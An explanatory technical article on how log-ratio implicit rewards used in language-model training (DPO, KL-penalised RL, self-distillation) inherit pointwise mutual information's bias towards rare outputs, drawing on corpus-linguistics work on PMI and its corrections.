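# Rare-event bias in rewards based on pointwise mutual information

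## Rewards that measure how much likelier a model makes a text

Many methods for training and scoring language models use a reward that compares the probabilities two models give the same text. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second (reference) model's. A text earns a high reward when the first model makes it much more likely than the reference model does, even if both probabilities are low. This log-ratio has the same form as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists use to find words that tend to occur together. PMI is known to rank rare events too high. Any score has this fault, called rare-event bias, if it ranks improbable outputs above more common ones that have better evidence behind them.

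### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y is then a product, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out:

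π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π stands for the model, and the bar means "given". A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.5, has probability about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Because such numbers are so small, people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The hundred-token response has a log-probability of −69.3 (natural logarithms, here and below).

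Raw log-probability is a poor measure of quality because each additional token lowers it or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Comparing two models' log-probabilities for the same text removes much of this problem, since length lowers both. The log-ratio of a whole response, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is exactly the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so scoring a complete response also gives a score for each token.

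### What a reward and a KL penalty do

A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good y is as a response to prompt x. It may come from a separate model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model being trained and adjusts it to make high-reward responses more probable.

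*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if only reward counts, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or on the few texts that tie for it. Even if that text really were the best one, nobody wants a model that can produce nothing else. Real rewards are also imperfect, and a model can learn so much from one reward that its performance elsewhere drops. Nathan Lambert calls this over-optimisation in his short textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chapter outline from Manning, the book's publisher, lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms.

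The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model moves away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the model in training:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the positive number β sets how heavily moving away is penalised. The log-ratio therefore enters the objective as a penalty, but a few lines of algebra turn it into a reward.

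### Deriving the implicit reward

Take one prompt x. The quantity to maximise is the average, over responses sampled from π, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both terms fit under one logarithm, and the expression becomes

−β log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The product π_ref exp(r/β) in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

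π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists the conditions: both models must give every response some probability, and Z(x) and the averages must be finite. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

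r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. (Some papers write exp(βr) instead of exp(r/β), which makes their β the inverse of this one.)

To illustrate the identity, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, β is 1, and Z is about 1.22.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at the optimum | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
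| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.739 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.061 | 1.80 |

The log-ratios are one unit apart, just as the rewards are, and the two columns differ by log Z (0.20). Answer C has the highest log-ratio but is still the least probable answer. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty, which raises C's probability to 0.259 and doubles the gap in log-ratio between A and C from 2 to 4. Multiplying that gap by β gives the original difference of 2.

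*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, turned this identity into a training method, DPO. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. DPO substitutes β log(π/π_ref) for the reward and trains π to give the preferred response the larger value. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the unknown β log Z(x) cancels, and DPO needs no separately trained scorer. The log-ratio, when used as a reward in this way, is called the implicit reward.

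The algebra holds even if no one ever trained on such a reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as the result of training any other model on some reward, and that the log-ratio of the two equals this reward plus a constant for each prompt. Every model is therefore optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio, so the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that the reward measures anything valuable.

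Recovering a reward from models also loses two pieces of information, the reward's level and its scale. The level is lost because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Log-ratios are therefore useful only for ranking responses to the same prompt, not for comparing answers to different questions. The loss of scale comes up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, where Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) take the log-ratio of a small model after reinforcement learning to the same model before it, and use this as a reward for a larger model. They observe that the ratio contains the original reward divided by the original β, and neither number can be determined separately from the two saved models.

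### Pointwise mutual information

PMI compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(y; z) = log [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two events are independent, positive when they occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative when they do so less often. The events are single outcomes, such as a particular response and a particular test result. The mutual information of two variables is the average PMI over all pairs of their outcomes, weighted by how often each pair occurs. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this average is never negative, even though individual PMI values can be.

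The joint probability p(y, z) equals p(y|z) p(z), and it also equals p(z|y) p(y). Substituting each in turn gives two further forms of the same number:

PMI(y; z) = log [p(y|z) / p(y)] = log [p(z|y) / p(z)]

The left-hand form measures how much knowing z raises the probability of y. By Bayes' rule, it equals the right-hand form, which measures how much knowing y raises the probability of z.

Suppose that 20% of the programs a model writes pass all their tests, and that 60% of the programs with a certain algorithm do. The algorithm makes a pass three times as likely, so its PMI with passing is log 3, or 1.10. Passing programs are also three times as likely as programs in general to use the algorithm. If 30% of all programs use it, then 90% of passing programs do, and if only 1% of all programs use it, then 3% of passing programs do. The PMI is the same in both cases because it measures the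 strength of the evidence and leaves out the base rate, which is how probable the algorithm was before the test results were known.

Some recent rewards use the right-hand form directly. In *MaxIM* (2026), which trains a model to write running summaries, the reward starts from how probable a target text is given the summary and subtracts how probable it is with the summary blanked out. Without the subtraction, the score would also depend on how hard the target is to predict. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) does the same for images, rewarding a reasoning trace by how much adding it to the bare context raises the log-probability of a target image. In both designs, all summaries or traces competing over one target have the same denominator, so dividing by it cannot favour a rare one over a common one. Any such bias would arise when the ratio measures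 the probability of the model's own output, because each candidate output then has a different denominator.

### Three denominators

Rewards of that second kind fall into three families, according to what the output's probability is divided by.

| Comparison | Numerator: probability of the output | Denominator: probability of the output | Relation to PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned and initial model | Under a model after tuning | Under its pretrained or initial version | Analogy |
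| With and without privileged context | Under a model that has extra information in its prompt | Under the same model without that information | Exact if one joint distribution underlies both |
| Own prompt and other prompts | Given the prompt it answers | Averaged over unrelated prompts | Exact if the average comes before the logarithm |

The reward closest to the definition of pointwise mutual information compares a token's probability with and without privileged context. It appears in on-policy self-distillation, a training method in which a model writes an answer and a second copy of the model scores each token. The second copy's prompt includes privileged context z that the first copy didn't have, such as a worked solution, test results or an error message. A token earns a positive reward if it is more likely with z in the prompt than without it.

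Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Bayes' rule in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* to show that that reward, the log-ratio for one token, equals the change the token makes in the log-probability of z. Suppose the feedback z is "all tests pass", and its probability starts at 0.20 and moves to 0.30, 0.24 and then 0.60 over a three-token answer. The token rewards are log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, log(0.24/0.30) = −0.22 and log(0.60/0.24) = 0.92. The intermediate probabilities cancel in the sum, which leaves log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10, the PMI between the answer and the feedback, given the prompt.

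The result assumes that a single joint distribution over answers and feedback produces both sets of predictions, the ones with z and the ones without. Shen and colleagues call this "a modeling interpretation" and offer some empirical support for it at the position of the final answer, but training does not guarantee it. Under one joint distribution, the predictions without feedback must be an average of the predictions under each possible feedback. Suppose the model opens with "Therefore" at least 5% of the time when the prompt contains any worked solution, right or wrong, and 2% of the time when it contains none. Numbers that are all at least 5% cannot average to 2%, so no joint distribution exists, and part of the reward for "Therefore" reflects the mere presence of a solution. Shen and colleagues also show that the identity is exact only when the scoring copy is the same as the current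 model, and in practice the copy is usually a slightly older version.

It is harder to say what z would be when the reward compares a tuned model with its initial version, the form that *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) treats as canonical. Korbak and colleagues give the standard Bayesian picture, in which π_ref is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the optimum π* is the posterior. Ortega (2026) argues in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* that this picture is literally true only when the tuned model is the reference model conditioned on some event inside one fixed joint distribution. The reward signal that shifts behaviour must then be conditional PMI, up to scale and a constant for each context. In general, a KL-penalised update is only "posterior-like".

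Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Information* that for any two models that give every text some probability, there is an event X such that conditioning the reference model on X yields the tuned one. They choose an overall probability for X small enough that no conditional probability exceeds 1, then set the probability of X given each text to that overall probability times π/π_ref. In the three-answer example, an overall probability of 0.1 gives X a probability of 0.08 for answer A, 0.22 for B and 0.61 for C. This satisfies Bayes' rule, but X is built from the ratio it was supposed to explain, and nobody can check separately whether an answer has the property X. So for this family of rewards, PMI remains an analogy. The arithmetic of ratios carries over, but interpreting the reward as information about something outside the two models needs its own argument. The analogy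 is looser still when Christian and colleagues compare Google's Gemma with Meta's Llama, since neither model is an update of the other.

The comparison between a response's own prompt and other prompts needs no such assumption. Draw a prompt at random, let the model answer it, and the pair has a joint distribution by construction. The overall probability of the response is its probability averaged over all prompts, and

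log π(y|x) − log [average over prompts x′ of π(y|x′)]

is exactly the PMI between prompt and response. A stock phrase that suits almost any question scores near zero, and a response that fits one question only scores high.

Implementations tend to average the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas the formula takes the logarithm of their average. Shen and colleagues do this when they subtract a contrast term of this kind from the self-distillation reward, with the feedback held fixed. The average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the resulting score is on average at least as high as the formula's. The difference can be big, because a single prompt under which the response is nearly impossible can dominate the average of the logarithms. If a response has probability 0.1 under one unrelated prompt and 0.001 under another, the logarithm of the average is −2.99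 and the average of the logarithms is −4.61.

All three families divide by a probability that is small for unusual outputs, and a small denominator makes a large ratio, which is the usual complaint about PMI in word statistics. But the rare and common algorithms in the passing-programs example got the same score, because each made a pass equally likely, and C ranked first in the three-answer table only because it had the highest reward. The question is whether dividing by a reference probability rewards outputs for being rare or only stops rewarding them for being common.

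## Why pointwise mutual information ranks rare word pairs highest

The complaint that PMI favours rare events comes from people who counted words in newspapers. This bias is easy to analyse in their data because every probability in the formula is a count divided by a total.

Robert Fano defined pointwise mutual information in 1961 as the amount of information that one event provides about another. In 1990 Church and Hanks applied it to pairs of words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Until then psychologists had measured word associations by asking a few thousand people to write down a word in response to each of 200 others, which was costly and unreliable. Church and Hanks wanted to estimate these associations from large bodies of text instead. The results could help dictionary-makers find words that typically go together, and help text-recognition software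 choose between words that look alike. For example, if a scanner can't tell "farm" from "form", the neighbouring words "federal" and "credit" make "farm" more likely.

Church and Hanks counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words and calculated PMI in bits, using logarithms to base 2. A pair with 3 bits therefore occurs eight times as often as chance predicts. In 15 million words from the Associated Press, "nurses" followed "doctors" 30 times, and "doctors" followed "a" 41 times. A raw count would rank "a … doctors" first, but its PMI is only 0.95 bits, compared with 10.7 for "doctors … nurses". The word "a" occurs 284,690 times, so it appears near many words by chance, and in this case dividing by the base rates corrects for that.

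The same article includes a table of things people drink from Donald Hindle, whose parser extracted about 4.1 million combinations of subject, verb and object from another year of Associated Press text. Water was the object of "drink" 43 times, more than anything else, while beer was the object 29 times and martinis three times. But PMI ranks martinis first in the list of 19, with 12.6 bits, beer seventh with 9.9, and water second to last with 7.2.

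### A rising ceiling and small counts

Suppose a text contains 1,000,000 observed pairs of neighbouring words. Two words occur once each, and they happen to occur together. Two other words occur 1,000 times each, including 500 times together.

- Accidental pair: log₂ [0.000001 / (0.000001 × 0.000001)] = log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits
- Frequent pair: log₂ [0.0005 / (0.001 × 0.001)] = log₂ 500 = 9.0 bits

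The accidental pair scores 11 bits higher, a factor of 2,000, based on a single observation. This difference has two causes, which need different remedies.

PMI has an upper limit, which is highest when both words are rare. Two words can't occur together more often than either occurs at all, so p(x,y) can't exceed p(x) or p(y). Williams (2022) notes in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* that PMI therefore can't exceed the smaller of −log p(x) and −log p(y). Even if the two frequent words had never occurred apart, they would have scored only log₂ 1,000, or 10.0 bits, while any two words that occur only once, and occur together, score 19.9 bits. In Hindle's data, "martinis" as an object of "drink" also scores exactly the maximum. "Drink" was the verb in 660 combinations, which limits its objects to 12.6 bits, and "martinis" can only have reached that figure if it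 was the object of "drink" all three times it appeared. The same arithmetic implies that "water" was an object about 1,800 times, mostly of other verbs.

Manning and Schütze (1999) argue in the textbook chapter *Collocations* that PMI is a good measure of independence but a bad measure of dependence. Independent words score zero however common they are. Among pairs whose words occur only together, however, the rarest pair always scores highest.

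The effect also occurs when the dependence is imperfect. Williams illustrates this with smallpox records from Sheffield, which the statistician Udny Yule analysed in 1912. About half of the unvaccinated patients died, compared with about 5% of the vaccinated. Only 11.7% of the patients were unvaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying was 2.30 bits. If half the patients had been unvaccinated and both death rates had stayed the same, the PMI would have been 0.87 bits. Vaccination would have protected just as well, but the overall death rate would have been 27% instead of 10%, so the death rate among the unvaccinated would have been a smaller multiple of it.

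Rarity can raise pointwise mutual information only up to a limit in this way. Williams holds the odds ratio at 16 and makes both events rarer. An odds ratio of 16 means that the odds of one event are 16 times as high when the other occurs as when it doesn't.

| Probability of each event | PMI in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 3.64 |
| 0.001 | 3.96 |

The scores approach 4 bits (log₂ 16) but never exceed that, no matter how rare the pair is. So if the probabilities are right, a rare pair with a weak association keeps a low score, even though its maximum possible score is high.

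The accidental pair scores high because its count is small. The estimate that its two words always occur together rests on one occurrence, and chance produces many such pairs. Suppose that 10,000 of the words in first position and 10,000 of those in second position occur only once. If words paired up at random, each once-only first word would have a 1% chance of meeting a once-only second word, so about 100 such pairs would appear. All 100 would score 19.9 bits and fill the top of the ranking, though none would reflect a real association. Pairs that chance keeps apart do no such damage, because nobody looks at the bottom of the list.

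Manning and Schütze show how much error such scores contain. They took ten word pairs that occurred exactly once in the first 1,000 documents of a *New York Times* corpus, then recalculated their PMI from the full corpus of roughly 23,000 documents. All ten scores fell, by 2.7 bits on average. "Reds survived" dropped from 9.8 to 4.8 and "like offensive" from 6.0 to 0.4, while "marijuana growing", arguably a real phrase, lost only 1.2 bits. Six of the ten pairs still occurred only once in the full corpus, and Manning and Schütze consider all six scores inflated.

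Whether the ceiling is a fault depends on the purpose. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow, whose 1985 essay prompted Williams's paper, argued that a coincidence is suspicious only if the events are rare. People who monitor drug safety in effect agree, because they want to find reactions that hardly anyone has without the drug. They compare how often a reaction follows a drug with how often it occurs overall, which is PMI without the logarithm. But they can't investigate every report. Williams describes a method by William DuMouchel (1999) that treats each count as a random draw, assumes in advance that most drugs and reactions are unrelated, and averages the log-ratio over the values that remain plausible. A log-ratio based on one or two reports shrinks towards zero, and one based on hundreds barely moves. This corrects for the noise in small counts but doesn't remove the ceiling.

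### The corrections, scored on the same two pairs

Linguists have proposed many repairs. In the table, f is a count, p a probability, and m the smaller of f(x) and f(y).

| Score | Formula | Accidental pair | Frequent pair | Cause treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] | 19.9 | 9.0 | – |
| Minimum count | PMI, only if f(x,y) is at least 6 | excluded | 9.0 | Small counts |
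| Discounted PMI | PMI × f(x,y)/(f(x,y)+1) × m/(m+1) | 5.0 | 8.9 | Small counts |
| Positive PMI (PPMI) | max(PMI, 0) | 19.9 | 9.0 | Neither |
| Normalized PMI (NPMI) | PMI / −log₂ p(x,y) | 1.0 | 0.82 | Ceiling |
| PMI² | log₂ [p(x,y)² / (p(x) p(y))] | 0 | −2.0 | Ceiling |
| PMI³ | log₂ [p(x,y)³ / (p(x) p(y))] | −19.9 | −13.0 | Ceiling, with an added penalty on rarity |
| Smoothed contexts | log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p₀.₇₅(y))] | 8.5 bits ahead | – | Ceiling, in part |

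Church and Hanks used the simplest remedy, which was to leave out pairs that occurred five times or fewer. They called their measure unstable at small counts and described the threshold as arbitrary. Hindle's table has no such threshold, which is why it includes the martinis. Manning and Schütze mention a cutoff of three but object that cutoffs only ease the problem. For example, two words that occur six times each, always together, pass Church and Hanks's threshold and score 17.3 bits, still far above the frequent pair.

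Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin (2002) replaced the threshold with a discount that shrinks as counts rise. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) gives it in the form shown in the table. Both factors are one half for the accidental pair, so it keeps a quarter of its score and drops below the frequent pair, which loses 0.3%. But the discount shrinks quickly, so the pair with six occurrences keeps 73% of its score, or 12.7 bits, and still ranks above the frequent pair.

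Additive smoothing adds a small constant k to the count of every possible pair, including pairs that never occurred, before PMI is calculated as usual. Peter Turney and Michael Littman used it in 2003 to avoid dividing by zero, according to *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020). The addition barely changes large counts but swamps small ones. How well it works depends on k. With 10,000 possible words in each position and k = 0.001, the accidental pair's PMI falls to 13.2 bits, which is still higher than the frequent pair's 9.1. With k = 0.01, it falls to 7.6 bits, below the frequent pair's 9.7.

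Positive PMI (PPMI), which Yoshiki Niwa and Yoshihiko Nitta introduced in 1994, sets all negative scores to zero. It is sometimes listed among these remedies, but it leaves positive scores unchanged, so rare pairs still rank highest. It removes the scores of minus infinity that PMI gives to pairs that never occur, along with moderately negative scores, which are also hard to trust. Church and Hanks explain that if two words each occur ten times per million, chance predicts that they will coincide once in ten billion pairs, so in a corpus of some millions of words their absence is not meaningful evidence. PPMI is still useful, and Turney and Pantel report that it beat a wide range of alternatives when John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy compared measures of word similarity in 2007.

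### Normalizing the score

Gerlof Bouma's normalized PMI (2009) seems like a natural way to correct for PMI's maximum varying between word pairs. It divides PMI by −log p(x,y), the highest PMI possible for a pair with that joint probability. The result is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for independent words, and −1 in the limit for words that never occur together.

Bouma's formula can correct a ranking when counts are large. Manning and Schütze give an example from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, where the English word "house" often appears opposite both *chambre* and *communes* because the House of Commons is the *Chambre des communes*. The correct translation is *chambre*, but PMI ranks *communes* higher, at 4.2 bits to 4.1, because "house" appears in 92% of the sentences opposite *communes* and only 87% of those opposite *chambre*. PMI does not take into account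 that *chambre* appears opposite 73% of all the sentences with "house" and *communes* opposite only 11%. The counts run to thousands, so sampling noise does not explain the error. Bouma's formula gives *chambre* 0.86 and *communes* 0.56.

NPMI still ranks the accidental pair above the frequent one. The accidental pair gets a perfect 1.0, while the frequent pair gets 0.82 because each of its words occurs half the time without the other. Dividing by the ceiling gives all perfectly dependent pairs the same score, and a pair that occurred once by accident counts as perfectly dependent. Normalizing a score therefore does not by itself remove the bias. If anything, it makes the bias harder to notice, because the gap looks small on the shorter scale, whereas a score of 19.9 bits might have raised suspicion.

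The PMI^k family of measures, from Béatrice Daille's 1994 thesis on extracting technical terms, raises the joint probability in PMI to the power k. Role and Nadif (2011) analyse how these variants behave in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*. PMI² equals PMI + log p(x,y), so it subtracts the same quantity by which NPMI divides. Every perfectly dependent pair scores zero, whatever its frequency, and every other pair scores below zero. The accidental pair therefore still ranks above the more frequent one, with a score of 0 against −2. PMI³ adds log p(x,y) a second time. The first addition already cancels the higher maximum that PMI allows rarer pairs, so the second penalises rarity and reverses the order, with the accidental pair scoring −19.9 and the more frequent one −13.0.

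Role and Nadif tried both ends of this range on text from the English Wikipedia. The words with the highest PMI to "football" included "midfielder", "cornerbacks" and "goalkeepers". With PMI³, the top words included "league", "clubs" and "england". PMI³ corrects the preference for rare words, but its list is not necessarily better. Specialized words like "goalkeepers" are useful in a football glossary, while common words are more useful for widening a search. Role and Nadif cite an example from a search engine textbook, in which PMI's closest associates of "tropical" in a news collection were "trmm", "itto", "ortuno" and "kuroshio", although the collection also contained "forest", "rain" and "island". The same textbook warns that the corrections can go too far and bring up words that are too general. One comparison of word lists can't settle which k is right, and there is probably no single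 value that suits every use.

### Smoothing the context counts

The best measurements are of a milder correction, which Levy, Goldberg and Dagan borrowed from word2vec in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). Word2vec is a program that learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. A vector can also be built directly from the word's PPMI with each of its contexts, the words that occur near it. Two words with similar vectors should then have similar meanings. But a context word that occurs almost nowhere else gets a high PPMI from appearing near the word just once, so the largest entries in the vector often belong to extremely rare words, which words of similar meaning may not share as contexts.

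The correction raises every context count to the power 0.75 before turning the counts into probabilities:

p₀.₇₅(y) = f(y)^0.75 / Σ f(y′)^0.75

where the sum runs over all contexts y′. Rare contexts become more probable, the denominator of their PMI grows, and the score falls. In the example, one context word is 1,000 times as frequent as the other. After smoothing, it is only 178 times as frequent. The accidental pair's lead shrinks by 2.5 bits, from 11.0 to 8.5, whatever the other words in the text are. That is nowhere near enough to reverse the order.

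It helped all the same. Levy and colleagues built vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and checked them against six sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 100 points is perfect agreement. For PPMI vectors, the best configuration with smoothing compared with the best one without as follows:

| Test | Change in points |
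|---|---|
| WordSim, similarity | +1.3 |
| WordSim, relatedness | +2.8 |
| MEN | 0.0 |
| Mechanical Turk | +2.1 |
| Rare Words | +3.5 |
| SimLex-999 | +2.9 |

Smoothing adds 2.1 points on average across the six similarity tests. Levy and colleagues quote a gain of over 3 points per task, but that figure includes two tests on analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", on which accuracy rose by 2.7 and 9.2 points. Both sides of each comparison used settings chosen on the test data, so the differences show what smoothing can add under the best conditions. Two other ways of making vectors gained only about 0.3 points on average across the same six tests.

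Levy and colleagues call the bias towards rare words PMI's "Achilles' heel" and suggest that smoothing helps PPMI most because it reduces the weight of those words. The large gain on the Rare Words test fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of reducing that weight. They had already dropped every word with fewer than 100 occurrences, which removes accidents like the one in the example. A modest correction may have sufficed because this minimum count had removed the worst cases.

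### Weighing the evidence

All these scores start from PMI and adjust it. Ted Dunning started from a different question, namely how strongly the counts contradict the assumption that two words are independent. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, compares two explanations of the data. In one, word y is equally likely whether or not word x comes before it. In the other, it has one probability after x and another elsewhere. If y occurs k times in n places and has probability p in each, the likelihood of the data is

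L(p, k, n) = p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

Let k₁ and n₁ be the counts after x, and k₂ and n₂ the counts elsewhere. The separate probabilities that fit best are p₁ = k₁/n₁ and p₂ = k₂/n₂, and the best shared one is p = (k₁ + k₂)/(n₁ + n₂). The score, with natural logarithms, is

−2 log λ = 2 [log L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + log L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − log L(p, k₁, n₁) − log L(p, k₂, n₂)]

The accidental pair scores 29.6, with y occurring in the only place after x and in none of the other 999,999 places. The frequent pair scores about 5,829, with y occurring in 500 of the 1,000 places after x and in 500 of the remaining 999,000. The score correctly ranks the frequent pair far above the accidental one.

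The formula equals twice the number of observations times the mutual information, which is the average PMI over all four combinations of x or not-x with y or not-y. A pair's PMI is weighted by how often the pair occurred, so a huge value from one observation can contribute only a little. Some linguists compensated for the bias more simply by multiplying PMI by the pair's count, a method Manning and Schütze mention. This gives 19.9 for the accidental pair and 4,483 for the frequent pair.

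Dunning tried the likelihood-ratio test on 31,777 words of financial text from the Union Bank of Switzerland. The top pairs were "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". He also ranked the pairs by Pearson's chi-squared test, the usual test of independence at the time, which relies on an approximation that fails for small counts. Chi-squared put 18 pairs in a tie for first place, and 17 of them had occurred exactly once, including "poultry farms" and the misspelt "sees posibilities". PMI would also have ranked those 17 pairs far above "the swiss". By Dunning's counts, it gives each of them 15.0 bits and "the swiss", which occurred 110 times, 2.6. Chi-squared did choose the correct translation of "house" in Manning and Schütze's example, but the counts there were in the thousands, where the approximation is safe.

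The likelihood ratio also has drawbacks. It measures how sure one can be of an association, so a weak association can score high if there is enough text. "The swiss" ranks above "mineral water", although "mineral" is always followed by "water" in that text. A score of 29.6 is also well above 3.84, the test's usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. That threshold assumes a pair chosen in advance, and a search through millions of possible pairs will turn up many such accidents. This doesn't matter much for Dunning's purpose, since he used the score only to rank pairs. Combining the strength of an association with the evidence for it is difficult. Damani and Ghonge found that two measures that build statistical significance into PMI did worse than plain PMI on some tasks, and the results improved only after they changed how the measures incorporated significance.

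Some of these corrections depend on counts, and others depend only on proportions. Suppose the text were 1,000 times as long, with all proportions unchanged. The two once-only words would then occur 1,000 times each, always together, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Dunning's score for them would rise from 29.6 to about 29,600, and the Pantel–Lin discount would remove almost none of their 19.9 bits. NPMI, PMI², PMI³ and the smoothed version wouldn't change, so PMI³ would penalise the pair as heavily as when it occurred once. A formula that contains only probabilities can lower the scores of rare events, but it can't distinguish a well-attested rare event from a fluke. This limit applies to formulas that use only a language model's output, which consists of probabilities without counts.

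## Three ways a likelihood-ratio reward can favour rare outputs

When a reward is the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities, three separate effects can cause rare outputs to rank highest. They are easy to confuse because their results look the same.

An invented example keeps them apart. Someone asks a factual question, and the reference model and the tuned model give the possible answers these probabilities:

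| Output | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio | Highest possible log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: common, correct answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| B: "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| C: rare, specific claim | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 9.21 |
| D: junk string | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 27.63 |
| Everything else | 0.5499 | 0.299 | −0.61 | – |

The last row stands for all remaining texts, and the example assumes that tuning changed the probability of each by the same factor. The junk string has the highest log-ratio, followed by the rare claim and then "I don't know". The correct answer ranks fourth, although the tuned model gives it 60% of the time. Each of the other three outputs ranks above it for a different reason.

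### The ceiling

A tuned probability can't exceed 1, so the log-ratio can't exceed −log π_ref, and the implicit reward can't exceed −β log π_ref. PMI has the same ceiling. The reference model already gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40, so tuning could raise it by a factor of at most 2.5, for a score of 0.92. The rare claim scores 2.30 because its probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the correct answer would have scored lower even with a tuned probability of 1. A tuned probability above 0.80 would have put the correct answer ahead of "I don't know".

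The limit also applies to groups of outputs. If every output in a group has a log-ratio of at least s, the tuned probability of each is at least e^s times its reference probability. The tuned probabilities sum to no more than 1, so the reference probabilities sum to no more than e^−s. Outputs that score 6.91 or more therefore make up at most one in a thousand of the reference model's responses. High-scoring outputs may still be common in the tuned model's responses. For example, an output whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.9 would score 6.80, and it could be the behaviour the developers wanted.

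The ceiling on the reward matters most for single tokens and short answers. A token with a reference probability of 0.9 can receive a reward of at most 0.11, however well it fits. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a ceiling of 69.3, but its reward will rarely come close to that.

As with word pairs, a high ceiling on the score doesn't by itself produce a high score, and there is no obvious reason why tuning would make a junk string a thousand times more likely.

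### Errors in the tail

Suppose the junk string's probability rose by mistake, and a perfectly trained model would have left it at 10⁻¹². The error is one billionth, but it adds 6.91 to the log-ratio. An error of the same size in the correct answer's probability would change that answer's log-ratio by about two billionths. Ordinary training on text does little to correct such mistakes, because probability given to junk raises the training loss only by leaving less for real text, and losing a billionth raises the loss by about a billionth.

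Measuring these errors is difficult because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn, so they could compute the true probability of any string. Then they trained other models on samples from it. Their measure of error is itself a log-ratio, the new model's log-probability for a string minus the true log-probability.

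The new models gave genuine sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as sentences got rarer. LeBrun and colleagues also made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and found that the models gave the garbled versions too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the underestimates, but the improvement levelled off. In the invented example, errors like these would lower the estimated probability of the rare claim and raise that of the junk string. The models were small even for 2022, and the "language" they learned was another model's output, so the size of the errors doesn't transfer to current models, though the direction may.

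One cause is that a language model can't set every probability independently, because its last layer computes scores for its whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, from a much shorter list of numbers. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that if a model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ, it can't overestimate any probability by more than 1 − e^−δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, no probability is more than about 0.095 too high. But the overestimate of a *log*-probability has no upper limit, because the true probability may be zero.

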